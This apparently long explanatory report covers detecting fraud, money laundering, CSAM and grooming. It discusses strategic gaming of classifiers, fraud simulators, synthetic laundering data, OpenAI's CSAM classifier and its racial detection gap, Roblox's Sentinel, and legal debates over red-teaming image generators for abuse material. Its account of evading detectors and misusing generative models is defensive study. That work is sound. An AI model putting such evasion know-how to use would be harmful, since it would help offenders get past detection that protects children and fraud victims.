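This kind of adjustment works for costs that the paper calls separable, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where c₁ depends only on the starting point and c₂ only on the destination. For these costs, the researchers gave an efficient method of learning a near-optimal classifier. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that local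 optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve, are also hard to find. No efficient method can always find one unless two classes of problems that researchers generally believe to be different are the same.

Hardt and colleagues also simulated gaming on 7,076 reviews and tips from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their posts only slightly and the method used inaccurate estimates of how hard such changes were to make. A defender may therefore manage with rough estimates. However, the researchers also made up the "true" values, so the simulation shows that the method can tolerate errors but doesn't test it against actual spammers.

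### Where the assumptions fail

Real opponents know much less about each other than these players do. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and gains, but admitted this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and found efficient methods for some simple classifiers. A fraudster may therefore start with less information than the games assume and learn more over time.

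The defender's estimates are uncertain too. A bank can't easily observe what it costs a fraudster to change a payment, and the cost may differ between fraudsters. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the original training data were free of manipulation. But a payment company's past data already include fraud that adapted to earlier defenses, and the most successful cases may be labeled "legitimate".

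The school example works because the deserving families buy more books too, but ordinary cardholders don't study a bank's rules and adjust their shopping. A cutoff strict enough to account for gaming would therefore block some of their payments. Dalvi's game is closer to payment fraud in this respect, since only the malicious side changes its behavior.

In both games, the attacker also chooses from a fixed list of possible changes. Fraudsters can do something the designer never listed, which is one reason Dalvi and colleagues expected that such classifiers would always need regular human intervention.

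### Learning from a simulated fraudster

A company can try to infer a fraudster's preferences instead of assuming them. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with Ant International's records of real fraud. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for preferences that would explain a series of observed choices. The paper uses it to build a simulated fraudster that chooses each payment based on what happened to the previous ones. A stand-in for Ant's risk controls responds to each payment.

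The simulator comes close to being able to carry out attacks, though only inside a model of the payment system. The detector doesn't acquire that ability. It receives the simulated payments as labeled examples, equal to about 2.5% of its original training data.

Extra fraud examples might help only because they give fraud more weight in training. To check, the researchers also trained each detector with an equal number of repeated real fraud cases. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, compared with adding nothing. Recall here is the share of all fraud that falls in the 2% of payments with the highest scores.

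| Detector | Repeated real fraud | Simulated fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Ant's production model | +1.09 | +1.62 |
| TabFormer, which reads payment sequences | −1.68 | −1.61 |
| GraphSAGE, which uses links among payments | +1.10 | +4.56 |
| XGBoost, which uses decision trees | +0.33 | −0.05 |

The production model scored about half a percentage point higher with simulation than with repetition. Simulation's advantage was much larger for GraphSAGE, but XGBoost did better with the repeated cases.

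In a 30-day live test on part of Ant's payment traffic, adding simulated fraud raised recall from 40.7% to 43.9% for one production model and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. Ant says this caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment. The baseline in the live test had no added examples, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from modeling the fraudster and how much from giving fraud more weight.

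### Artificial money laundering

Money laundering means moving criminal money so that it appears legitimate. Everyone involved in a laundering scheme may want to keep it hidden, whereas a victim of card fraud has a reason to complain. Banks report suspicious activity to the authorities, but the suspicions are often unconfirmed. Each bank sees only transactions involving its own accounts, and privacy rules limit what banks can share. *TransXion* (2026), which presents a new artificial transaction dataset, quotes earlier researchers as saying that no real public data exist for comparing laundering detectors in banks.

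Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, built an artificial economy in which simulated people and companies pay salaries, buy supplies and hold accounts at several banks. Statistical distributions determine their behavior. A few of these people and companies have criminal income. They move some of it through eight previously published patterns, such as one account paying many others, or money passing through several accounts and returning to the first, and spend some in ordinary ways, such as paying employees.

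The program tags criminal money at its source and follows the tag through every later transfer. This turns published descriptions of behavior into labeled examples, with a complete set of labels that no bank could have.

The resulting datasets have up to 180 million transactions. In the versions with more laundering, about one transaction in 800 is criminal. On the smallest of these, a basic neural network that uses the links between accounts reached an F1 score of 28.7%. A more elaborate network reached 56.8%, and decision trees with extra features describing the links reached 63.2%. When criminals laundered money less often, the best score on a dataset of similar size was 27.3%. In a separate comparison, banks generally detected more when they shared transactions and a model than when each worked alone.

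### Do the results carry over to real banks?

To support their claim that their data were realistic, Altman and colleagues compared them with a study of 180 million transactions at an Italian bank, which had searched for two of the eight patterns. In both datasets, about one transaction in 21,000 belonged to one of these two patterns. The Italian study counted 855 schemes rather than individual transactions, so its figure assumes about ten transactions per scheme. The match suggests that the two patterns are about as common in the simulation as in the bank's records, but not that the payments within them look alike.

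A detector trained on one artificial dataset can fail on another, even when the same program generated both. Altman and colleagues trained detectors on the data with more laundering and tested them on the data with less. On medium-sized datasets, the elaborate network scored 36.6% this way, compared with 27.7% when it was trained on the data with less laundering. On small datasets, it scored zero until further training on the data with less laundering raised its score to 27.4%. Real transactions could differ from either dataset much more than the two differ from each other.

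Newer simulators try to include more of the difficulties that banks face. For *AMLgentex*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) worked with two Swedish banks, Handelsbanken and Swedbank. They adjusted their simulation so that a simple detector would raise mostly false alarms, because published studies estimate that 90–98% of alerts from banks' rule-based systems are false. With 60% of the labels available, the better detectors had an average precision of only about 15% at levels of recall above 60%.

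They also had the simulated launderers switch to new patterns halfway through. Detection got worse, improved for a while, then got worse again. The temporary improvement came from new schemes that began with the same steps as old ones. A detector trained on past behavior can therefore recognize some new methods if they reuse parts of old ones. But the launderers switched on a schedule, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated criminals can't learn from detection and adjust, so the simulation doesn't test how well a detector works against opponents who respond to it.

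High scores on artificial data should be read with caution for the same reason. Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *AMLNet*, report an F1 score of 90% on transactions from their own generator. They also tested their detector on SynthAML, an outside dataset matched to statistics from a Danish bank, but those transactions are artificial too. Neither Altman and colleagues nor Östman and colleagues tested their detectors on real transactions. Altman and colleagues suggest training on artificial data first and then on a bank's own records, which seems more realistic than giving a bank a detector trained only on artificial data.

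### Public warning signs and secret thresholds

The patterns in these simulators are public, and authorities also publish warning signs. Östman and colleagues, for instance, based some of their detector's features on information from the Swedish police. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires institutions to monitor transactions but doesn't prescribe how. Institutions choose the thresholds at which a warning sign triggers an alert, and they generally keep those thresholds secret.

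Publishing warning signs helps banks with few cases of their own and lets researchers build tests without access to customers' records. Experienced criminals probably learn little from these lists, as with a catalog of known spam tricks. A single sign is also weak evidence on its own. In Östman and colleagues' simulator, one account paying many others appears among both the normal and the criminal patterns, since an employer paying salaries also fits that description.

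A criminal who knows the threshold for an alert can still launder money by staying just below it. A content policy is different because someone who reads it and writes a post that barely complies has still followed the rules.

Hardt and colleagues argued that keeping a classifier secret is "not a robust solution". Information can leak, and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. People also have an interest in understanding decisions that affect them, and regulations sometimes require an explanation. The researchers hoped to design classifiers that work even when public, but accepted that secrecy might be necessary in some cases.

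Makers of simulators have disagreed about whether to release them. Altman and colleagues released their data but kept the program that generates it, because they feared that launderers could adjust its output and check the results against any detector they could obtain. Two years later, Östman and colleagues released their program, arguing that it contains only documented criminal behavior and that launderers can't reproduce a bank's detection system to practice against. Their case for openness therefore depends partly on banks keeping their thresholds secret. They withheld judgment on future versions, which might have to go only to trusted collaborators if they produce more realistic data.

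The evidence on whether disclosure helps fraudsters comes mostly from simulations. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, an attacker with full knowledge got every spam message past a filter that wasn't expecting changes. A filter prepared for those changes did about as well against that attacker as the ordinary filter did with no attacker. The harm from disclosure therefore depends heavily on whether the defender has planned for it. These results don't measure how much a fraudster would gain from a single published warning sign or a leaked threshold. Measuring that would require comparing fraud before and after a disclosure, preferably with similar institutions whose rules stayed secret.

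Some of the secrecy also protects business interests. Revolut reports only relative improvements because it considers the absolute figures commercially sensitive, and Visa withholds both its measure of success and the names of the attributes its model uses. This makes their claims hard to assess. Ant published the recall of its models at a stated budget, but not the scores that lead to a block. Other researchers can compare their own detectors with those figures, but a fraudster can't use them to tell whether a particular payment will go through.

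## Detecting child sexual abuse images and grooming

An image of child sexual abuse is itself the evidence, unlike a payment record, so a detector can ignore what the person who uploaded it wants or will do next. Examples to train the detector on are hard to get, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. In grooming, someone methodically builds up a child's trust to prepare for abuse. A platform already has the messages, but the evidence may be spread over weeks of conversation that looks mostly innocent.

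### Matching fingerprints of known images

The older method of finding CSAM is hash matching. First, a trained person confirms that an image shows abuse, often at an organization such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of suspected CSAM. Software then converts the image into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies it. A platform hashes every upload the same way and compares the result with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Perceptual hashes change little when an image is copied or resized, so ordinary copies still match.

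Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, dominates this kind of detection, according to *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, also lists tools from Meta and YouTube. It points developers to hash lists from NCMEC, including one for AI-generated material, and to a matching service that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers small companies.

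A hash list is a set of labeled examples, each of which identifies only one picture. The list contains no information about what abuse looks like in general or how offenders behave. A platform can use the hashes without having the pictures.

For the same reason, hash matching can't find new images. ROOST, which builds open-source safety tools, attributes much of the new material to generative AI and to sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's sexual images (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). François and colleagues consider new images the most likely to show a child who is still being abused, so a method limited to known images misses some of the most urgent cases.

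### Recognizing images nobody has seen before

A classifier estimates how likely it is that an image shows abuse, whether or not anyone has seen the image before. François and colleagues count fewer than five such classifiers on the market and describe two ways of building them. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed CSAM. Others combine a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age to infer whether an image may be CSAM.

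The combined method, known as a proxy, resembles a written rule broken into two questions. Developers can train a model to answer each question without using any abuse images. However, some abuse doesn't fit the two questions, and a classifier trained on real cases can learn other indicators. François and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may handle some borderline images differently, so neither method is better for every image. They report that an engineer choosing between products usually can't find out which method a vendor used.

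### Who can train and check a classifier

OpenAI explains in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that US law forbids possessing or creating child sexual abuse material, and concludes that testing AI models with such material is illegal, even if it is simulated. Developers of other defenses can pay people to write hateful posts or can generate artificial examples of fraud, but developers of detectors for child sexual abuse images can't freely make test images. OpenAI has asked governments for legal protection that would make safety testing easier.

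The law restricts testing detection tools as much as training them. A university researcher who doubts a vendor's figures can't collect abuse images to repeat the test, and neither can a platform deciding whether to buy the product. François and colleagues say organizations routinely abandon child safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. Even with lawful access, a test needs experts to label the images. The restrictions also protect people, since children suffer again each time someone views the images, and viewing them can harm investigators' mental health.

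A developer can reduce how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) it holds. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier, built with the child safety organization Thorn, that converts an image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Hive then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. This avoids storing CSAM while the system is in use, but someone still needed examples to train the classifier.

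François and colleagues propose testing models on a closed server run by a trusted organization such as NCMEC. The organization would keep a set of verified images, and developers would submit models without ever seeing the images. The server would run each model and return its error rates by type of content, demographic group and origin of the image. Buyers could then compare products for the first time. The operator would probably have to limit how often developers could submit, since a developer who tried enough versions could end up tuning a model to the test.

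### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

In 2025, OpenAI checked uploads with hash matching and a classifier made by Thorn. On November 16, 2026, it released its own tool, the CSAM Image Classifier, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier scores how likely an image is to be CSAM. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated, which can help reviewers decide what to look at first.

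NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the partnership let OpenAI train and test on data from past cases under controlled access. OpenAI obtained labeled examples through an organization that already handles such material, so it needed neither a proxy nor a model that could produce abuse images.

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) accompanied the release. A model card is a short document that describes how developers built a model, how well it works and where it fails. According to ROOST, no one had published one for a CSAM classifier before. OpenAI's card describes the classifier's categories, architecture and training, and how OpenAI handled the data and chose the version to launch. It also covers the removal of duplicate images, which matters because the same picture can circulate in many copies. If copies appeared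 in both the training and test data, the test would partly measure what the classifier had memorized.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier on a fixed set of labeled images and on live traffic. The fixed set included photographs and AI-generated images, and the classifier did worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI did not test it on video. According to the card, precision on live traffic can differ greatly from precision on a fixed set because abuse is usually far more common in the fixed set.

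### What 48% fewer flags means

In the live evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number that showed abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI added that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

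These claims are consistent, because the last one follows from the others. Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images, 100 of which show abuse. The new classifier would flag 520 and still find about 100, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. The comparison also implies that at least about 48% of the existing tool's flags were wrong, since the new classifier found roughly all the same abuse with 520 flags for every 1,000.

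The reduction is substantial for reviewers, since every image removed from the queue is a harmless one that a person would otherwise have examined. A better classifier could instead find more abuse images with the same number of reviews, but this comparison doesn't show that OpenAI found more.

Finding the same number of images also doesn't show how many both tools missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to examine a sample of images that neither tool flagged. Because abuse images are rare, the sample would need to be very large, and nearly all of it would be people's innocent pictures. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), the images came from ChatGPT, so the reduction in human reviews could be different on a photo-sharing site or in a children's game.

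### What the partners found

Three companies that tried the classifier before its release reported different measures:

| Company | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision for new material, at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a particular penalty |
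| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children | Recall for one kind of material |

The 72% is encouraging because hash matching alone could not have found new images. Some of the remaining 28% may have been known CSAM rather than errors. But the figure covers only the flags that the classifier scored highest, so it doesn't show how much abuse received a lower score.

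Precision also depends on how common abuse is among the images a company checks. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images. If one image in 100 is abusive, the classifier can reach a precision of 72% while wrongly flagging about one harmless image in 300. If one in 10,000 is abusive, it can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless image in 30,000 to reach the same precision. A platform can't assume it will get fal's result without knowing how its own traffic compares with fal's.

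The invideo AI figure doesn't measure precision, because a company may confirm a violation but choose a penalty other than a ban, or ban a user for several reasons at once. SafetyKit's 90% would be more informative alongside the share of harmless drawings that the classifier flagged.

### Unequal detection

OpenAI reported the classifier's performance by the estimated age, race and sex of the children. Its main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images tagged as showing Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of children in the other groups.

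An overall figure could easily hide a gap of this size. If a tenth of the test images were tagged Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its overall recall would still be about 85%, and a platform would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the consequences depend on whether the test set resembles real cases. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier processes. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or the images tagged Black may have been harder to classify for some other reason, and each problem would need a different remedy. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but also send more harmless pictures to reviewers.

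Rodriguez and colleagues found no reason to assume that competing classifiers do better. Researchers have documented similar disparities in other moderation systems, and no other maker of a CSAM classifier has published comparable figures. A classifier trained on the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database might perform much better or worse. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and demonstrate an improvement, and they expect every other provider to check for the same problem.

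### What is still missing

A platform can't learn from the model card whether OpenAI's classifier is better than Thorn's or Google's, because that requires testing the products on the same images. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data, and OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

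Rodriguez and colleagues are not fully independent of the release they assessed. Two of the five, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have held senior positions at ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, ROOST's free software for reviewing and reporting content. Their criticism of the racial gap shows they were willing to publicize a serious weakness. But they relied on results OpenAI published, and a closed test server would provide stronger evidence.

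### Why access is limited

OpenAI provides the classifier for free, but only to organizations that apply and are approved. ROOST explains that an applicant must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and that other free tools for finding new CSAM have the same requirement. A platform without those abilities could accumulate probably illegal images with no proper way to handle them. A trained person has to decide whether an image shows abuse, because the classifier's score isn't enough to establish that.

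These conditions could exclude the small platforms that most need help. According to ROOST, a few companies file the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers file few or none. Coop gives an organization the review queue and reporting system that OpenAI requires. If more platforms adopt such tools, reports may rise even if abuse does not.

Vetting also makes it harder for an offender to use the classifier. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it produces only scores, though an offender could still use those to look for weaknesses in the classifier. OpenAI runs the classifier only on its own systems, so it can see which organization is sending images and withdraw access if necessary.

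Publishing weaknesses is a separate decision. Like Hardt and colleagues, François and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy, and they want platforms to use several defenses so that no single failure defeats them. They take this argument from cybersecurity and don't offer measurements from child safety. The racial gap is a hard case for their position because it is more specific than an overall error rate. But a platform that knows about the gap can send more images to reviewers or add another detector.

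### Grooming as a pattern over time

Hash matching has no equivalent for grooming, because offenders don't repeat a known conversation word for word. A friendly question that would be harmless on its own may be worrying as part of a longer exchange between an adult and a child. Detection therefore requires tracking how someone behaves over time. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of research on online grooming, cites work that uses behavioral features to detect grooming early in a conversation.

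The game platform Roblox has published a detailed account of Sentinel, a system that does this on a large scale. Roblox began using Sentinel in late 2024 and released the software publicly in August 2025. Roblox (2025) reported traffic of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. A detector that judged every message separately and wrongly flagged only one in a million would still produce about 6,100 false flags a day.

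Examples of grooming are also scarce. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) notes that ordinary classifiers have difficulty with rare cases. Roblox's system, Sentinel, instead compares messages with two collections of examples, one harmless and one harmful. The harmless examples come from users with a long record of good conduct and include the slang and habits of speech common on Roblox. The 13,000 harmful examples come from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment.

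Sentinel relies on harmful conversations that people selected and labeled to recognize new ones. Roblox contrasts it with tools that rely on "static rules and labeled examples", but Sentinel differs in how it uses its labeled examples. It looks for messages with a similar meaning, so it can respond to wording that doesn't appear in the collection.

### How Sentinel scores a user

Sentinel collects chat in one-minute snapshots and converts each message into an embedding. It then measures how close the message is to the examples in each collection, using cosine similarity:

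similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the embedding of the new message and b is the embedding of an example. The result is close to 1 when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, meaning the messages are similar in content and style. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score. Sentinel discards messages that don't clearly resemble either collection.

The next step combines a user's scores over time. An average would work poorly, since a few worrying messages can disappear among many ordinary ones. Sentinel measures skewness instead, which shows whether a small number of unusually high scores are pulling the distribution to one side. A standard formula is

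skewness = average of ((x − m) / s)³,

where x is the score of each message, m is the user's average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Cubing gives the most extreme scores much more weight.

Suppose two users each send 100 messages, with an average score of 0.03. One user's scores are spread evenly just above and below 0.03, so the skewness is 0. The other user has 97 messages that score 0 and three that score 1, for a skewness of about 5.5. If that user had sent 200 messages, six of which scored 1, the skewness would be the same, so sending more messages doesn't by itself make someone look more dangerous.

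When a user's pattern looks worrying enough, Sentinel flags it for a trained analyst, often a former FBI or CIA agent. The analyst investigates and decides whether Roblox should act or make a report. These decisions supply new examples for the collections, which helps Sentinel keep up when offenders change their behavior. Because this defense is reactive, Roblox doesn't have to simulate an offender.

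### What Roblox's results show

Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this approach, and says it caught many of them before a user could report them. S&P Global later quoted a figure of 75% for the share of what the company reports to NCMEC that its algorithms had flagged without any user report. That figure covers all of Roblox's algorithms, so it doesn't show that Sentinel had improved.

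These results suggest that Sentinel finds cases that would otherwise come to light later or not at all. Its precision can't be calculated from them, because Roblox didn't publish how many users the analysts investigated to produce the 1,200 reports. Recall is even harder to establish, since a child may never tell anyone about grooming. The results therefore can't settle the wider dispute over the company's record. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported that Roblox released Sentinel while facing lawsuits and criticism that accused it of doing too little to protect children.

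François and colleagues want developers of grooming detectors to disclose where their training conversations came from and how well the detectors handle different languages. Roblox described the sources of its data in some detail, but it didn't report Sentinel's results for each of the dozens of languages it says its users chat in.

Other platforms may not get the same results from Sentinel. ROOST, which now helps distribute it, says each platform fills the two collections with examples from its own users. The examples can then reflect that platform's slang, but a new platform may have few confirmed cases to start with. This setup also means a platform can share the software without sharing children's conversations, and downloading it doesn't automatically give someone a library of grooming messages. Version 2.0 lets platforms test Sentinel on their own labeled data and shows reviewers which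 messages led to a flag. Platforms could use that test to measure and publish precision and recall, which Roblox did not report.

Artificial data can help with some parts of the problem. Roblox has released a classifier that recognizes when someone asks for or gives out personal information, along with a benchmark of artificial group chats that other developers can download to compare their own classifiers. Developers of image detectors have no public equivalent because possession laws prevent anyone from distributing a set of abuse images.

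## Testing image generators for child abuse material without producing it

Before releasing an image generator, its developer wants to know whether users could make it produce CSAM. For most kinds of harm, a red team (people authorized to simulate attacks) tries to get the forbidden output and records how often it succeeds. With CSAM, a successful attempt creates an illegal image. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, point out that even an unsuccessful attempt breaks the law in several jurisdictions, including the United States. NCMEC can test a detector for its developer on images from past cases, but testing a generator directly can create new ones.

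The Internet Watch Foundation, or IWF (2026), found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some offenders get around the safeguards of a general-purpose generator. Others download a model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting model, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A developer therefore needs to know how well its product resists misuse, while a website that hosts other people's models needs to know which ones offenders have altered for abuse.

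### Testing the parts separately

Developers who can't test directly whether a model produces child abuse material can check whether it has the abilities it would need to do so. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Thorn suggests a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can also produce sexual images of children. A developer can check for each ability separately without producing an illegal image.

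Removing one of the two subjects from the training data may not stop a model from combining them. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described to Mithani a harmless experiment in which her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still combine that concept with another to show a child wearing glasses. The result was preliminary, but Suriyakumar and colleagues cite later research that also found filtering only partly effective.

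Checking the two abilities separately also doesn't show whether safeguards work. A commercial generator usually has filters that block certain requests or images, and these may work well or badly regardless of what the underlying model can draw. In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), David Hanson, a British Home Office minister, wrote that without direct tests, developers can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

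### The British testing defense

Britain has decided to allow authorized organizations to run direct tests. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026, and its section 111 took effect on June 29. The section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain crimes. The defense can cover testing whether a technology could be used to create prohibited material, which is what the developer of a general-purpose generator wants to know. It can also cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology for that purpose, which is closer to the hosting website's problem.

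Section 112 lists the crimes, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The crimes include possessing written advice on how to abuse children, as well as offenses involving indecent photographs and other prohibited images of children, extreme pornography, and fake intimate images of adults. Hanson explained that an earlier version of the defense covered only CSAM, and that the government had widened it so that testers could also check whether a model gives advice on grooming. The defense can therefore apply to chatbots that produce only text.

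The Act doesn't specify what kinds of organization may test. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The UK's AI Security Institute expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Under the Act, regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorization, allow the government to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

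The law leaves most of the practical safeguards to those regulations. AISI says it will work with the Home Office and outside experts to design them to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect testers' wellbeing. Section 111 doesn't protect a tester until the regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorized that tester. Testing therefore may not have begun, even though the section is in force.

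Testing is also voluntary under this section, so a developer that doesn't want to know the results can choose not to apply. Asked in a parliamentary question in early 2026 about making tests compulsory, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to existing law and the measures in the bill (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, some campaigners thought the government's plan did not go far enough.

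### When possessing the model is a crime

The same Act makes it an offense to create, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. British law already banned the images but not these generators. The new offense had not taken effect as of August 2026.

Once it does, an auditor could be at legal risk without producing any images, because examining a suspicious model usually requires having a copy. The Act provides a defense for people who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It also provides defenses for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, and protects a hosting service that didn't know what a user had uploaded and acts promptly once it finds out. An auditor would probably qualify for one of these defenses, but an official authorization would be easier to prove in court than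 a good purpose. The government's factsheet confirms that the testing defense can cover possession of such models.

### The case for an American safe harbor

American federal law has no equivalent protection. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor law that would let companies red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red teamers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such restriction. OpenAI has asked for similar protection. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but those exemptions don't protect companies from stricter federal law.

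Some options are quicker than legislation. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the federal law on computer hacking. The president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either the order or the letter. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn argues that this wouldn't work on a large scale.

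Legal uncertainty already slows the work. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said that when one of its models performs poorly, the team has to wait for feedback from partners that can legally store and review CSAM. Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Companies rarely discuss their own testing in public. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material but did not describe how.

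### Objections to direct testing

An offender could pose as a safety worker to gain legal cover for making CSAM. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make impersonation harder but exclude independent researchers unless the company hired them. A company might prefer not to hire its critics. The British government can avoid this problem by authorizing a charity directly.

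A more serious objection is that the test itself may harm a child. Mithani reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included images of real abuse. According to the British factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models altered to depict 128 named victims. Testing one of those models directly could create a new abuse image of someone who has already been abused. The objection is weaker for a general-purpose model that nobody has trained on a particular child, though a tester can't guarantee that an image will resemble no real person.

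A successful test also leaves behind the image and a record of how the tester obtained it. If the record leaked before the developer fixed the weakness, it could significantly help offenders. Someone has to look at the results, too. Such testing is easier to justify if the developer has agreed in advance to act on the findings.

Pfefferkorn has also encountered a political objection in Congress that a safe harbor would help large technology companies when lawmakers should be punishing them. That seems a poor reason to prevent testing, because Congress could protect a company's tests without protecting a decision to release a model that failed them.

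### Auditing a model from the inside

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed an audit that avoids most of these problems because it never produces an image. It examines adapters, small files that specialize a downloadable image generator, for example to paint in watercolor. People make them with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. Adapters are also easy to share. Users of one hosting site, CivitAI, train hundreds of thousands in a month, far too many for anyone to test by generating pictures.

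The generators in this study turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. The audit, called Gaussian probing, gives the adapted model noise without a text prompt. It records and averages some of the numbers the model calculates, but never turns the result into a picture. Because an adapter changes the model's calculations, these averages contain information about what the adapter is for. A classifier is trained on the averages from adapters with a known purpose, then used to predict the purpose of new ones.

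This still requires labeled examples, and each example is an adapter that someone made to produce CSAM. Authorized organizations kept the adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. The paper omits where they came from and how they were verified. The researchers chose not to tune the noise, which might have improved detection, because tuned inputs might accidentally produce CSAM and the tuning might legally count as intent to produce it.

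### Content or superficial clues

A classifier could tell the adapters apart without recognizing anything about their content. On CivitAI, for instance, people who made adapters for adult pornography tended to use different training settings from people who made ordinary ones. An offender could easily copy the ordinary settings, so a detector that relied on the difference would soon stop working.

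The researchers compared their method, Gaussian probing, with one that reads an adapter's stored numbers directly, using about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen adult adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. At first the two methods scored about the same, 0.924 for Gaussian probing and 0.920 for direct reading. Then they removed one superficial difference from the test adapters without changing what the adapters did. The score for direct reading fell to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.943.

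This is good evidence against one simple form of evasion. The researchers call for more work on other forms. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately and publish it only after users of the method have a fix.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (July 2026) returns to reading the stored numbers, but summarizes them by the main directions in which an adapter changes the model. It reports that this summary reveals an adapter's training subject across several datasets and base models. The method doesn't run the generator, so it needs much less computing power than Gaussian probing. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a different summary, so the weakness they found in direct reading may not apply to this method.

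### What perfect recall means here

In the main test, Gaussian probing found every CSAM adapter for all three generators. The table also shows the highest true miss rate that would still produce a perfect result by luck one time in 20.

| Generator | CSAM adapters tested | Recall | Miss rate still plausible | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | 15% | Under 1% |
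| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 100% | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 4% | 4.2% |

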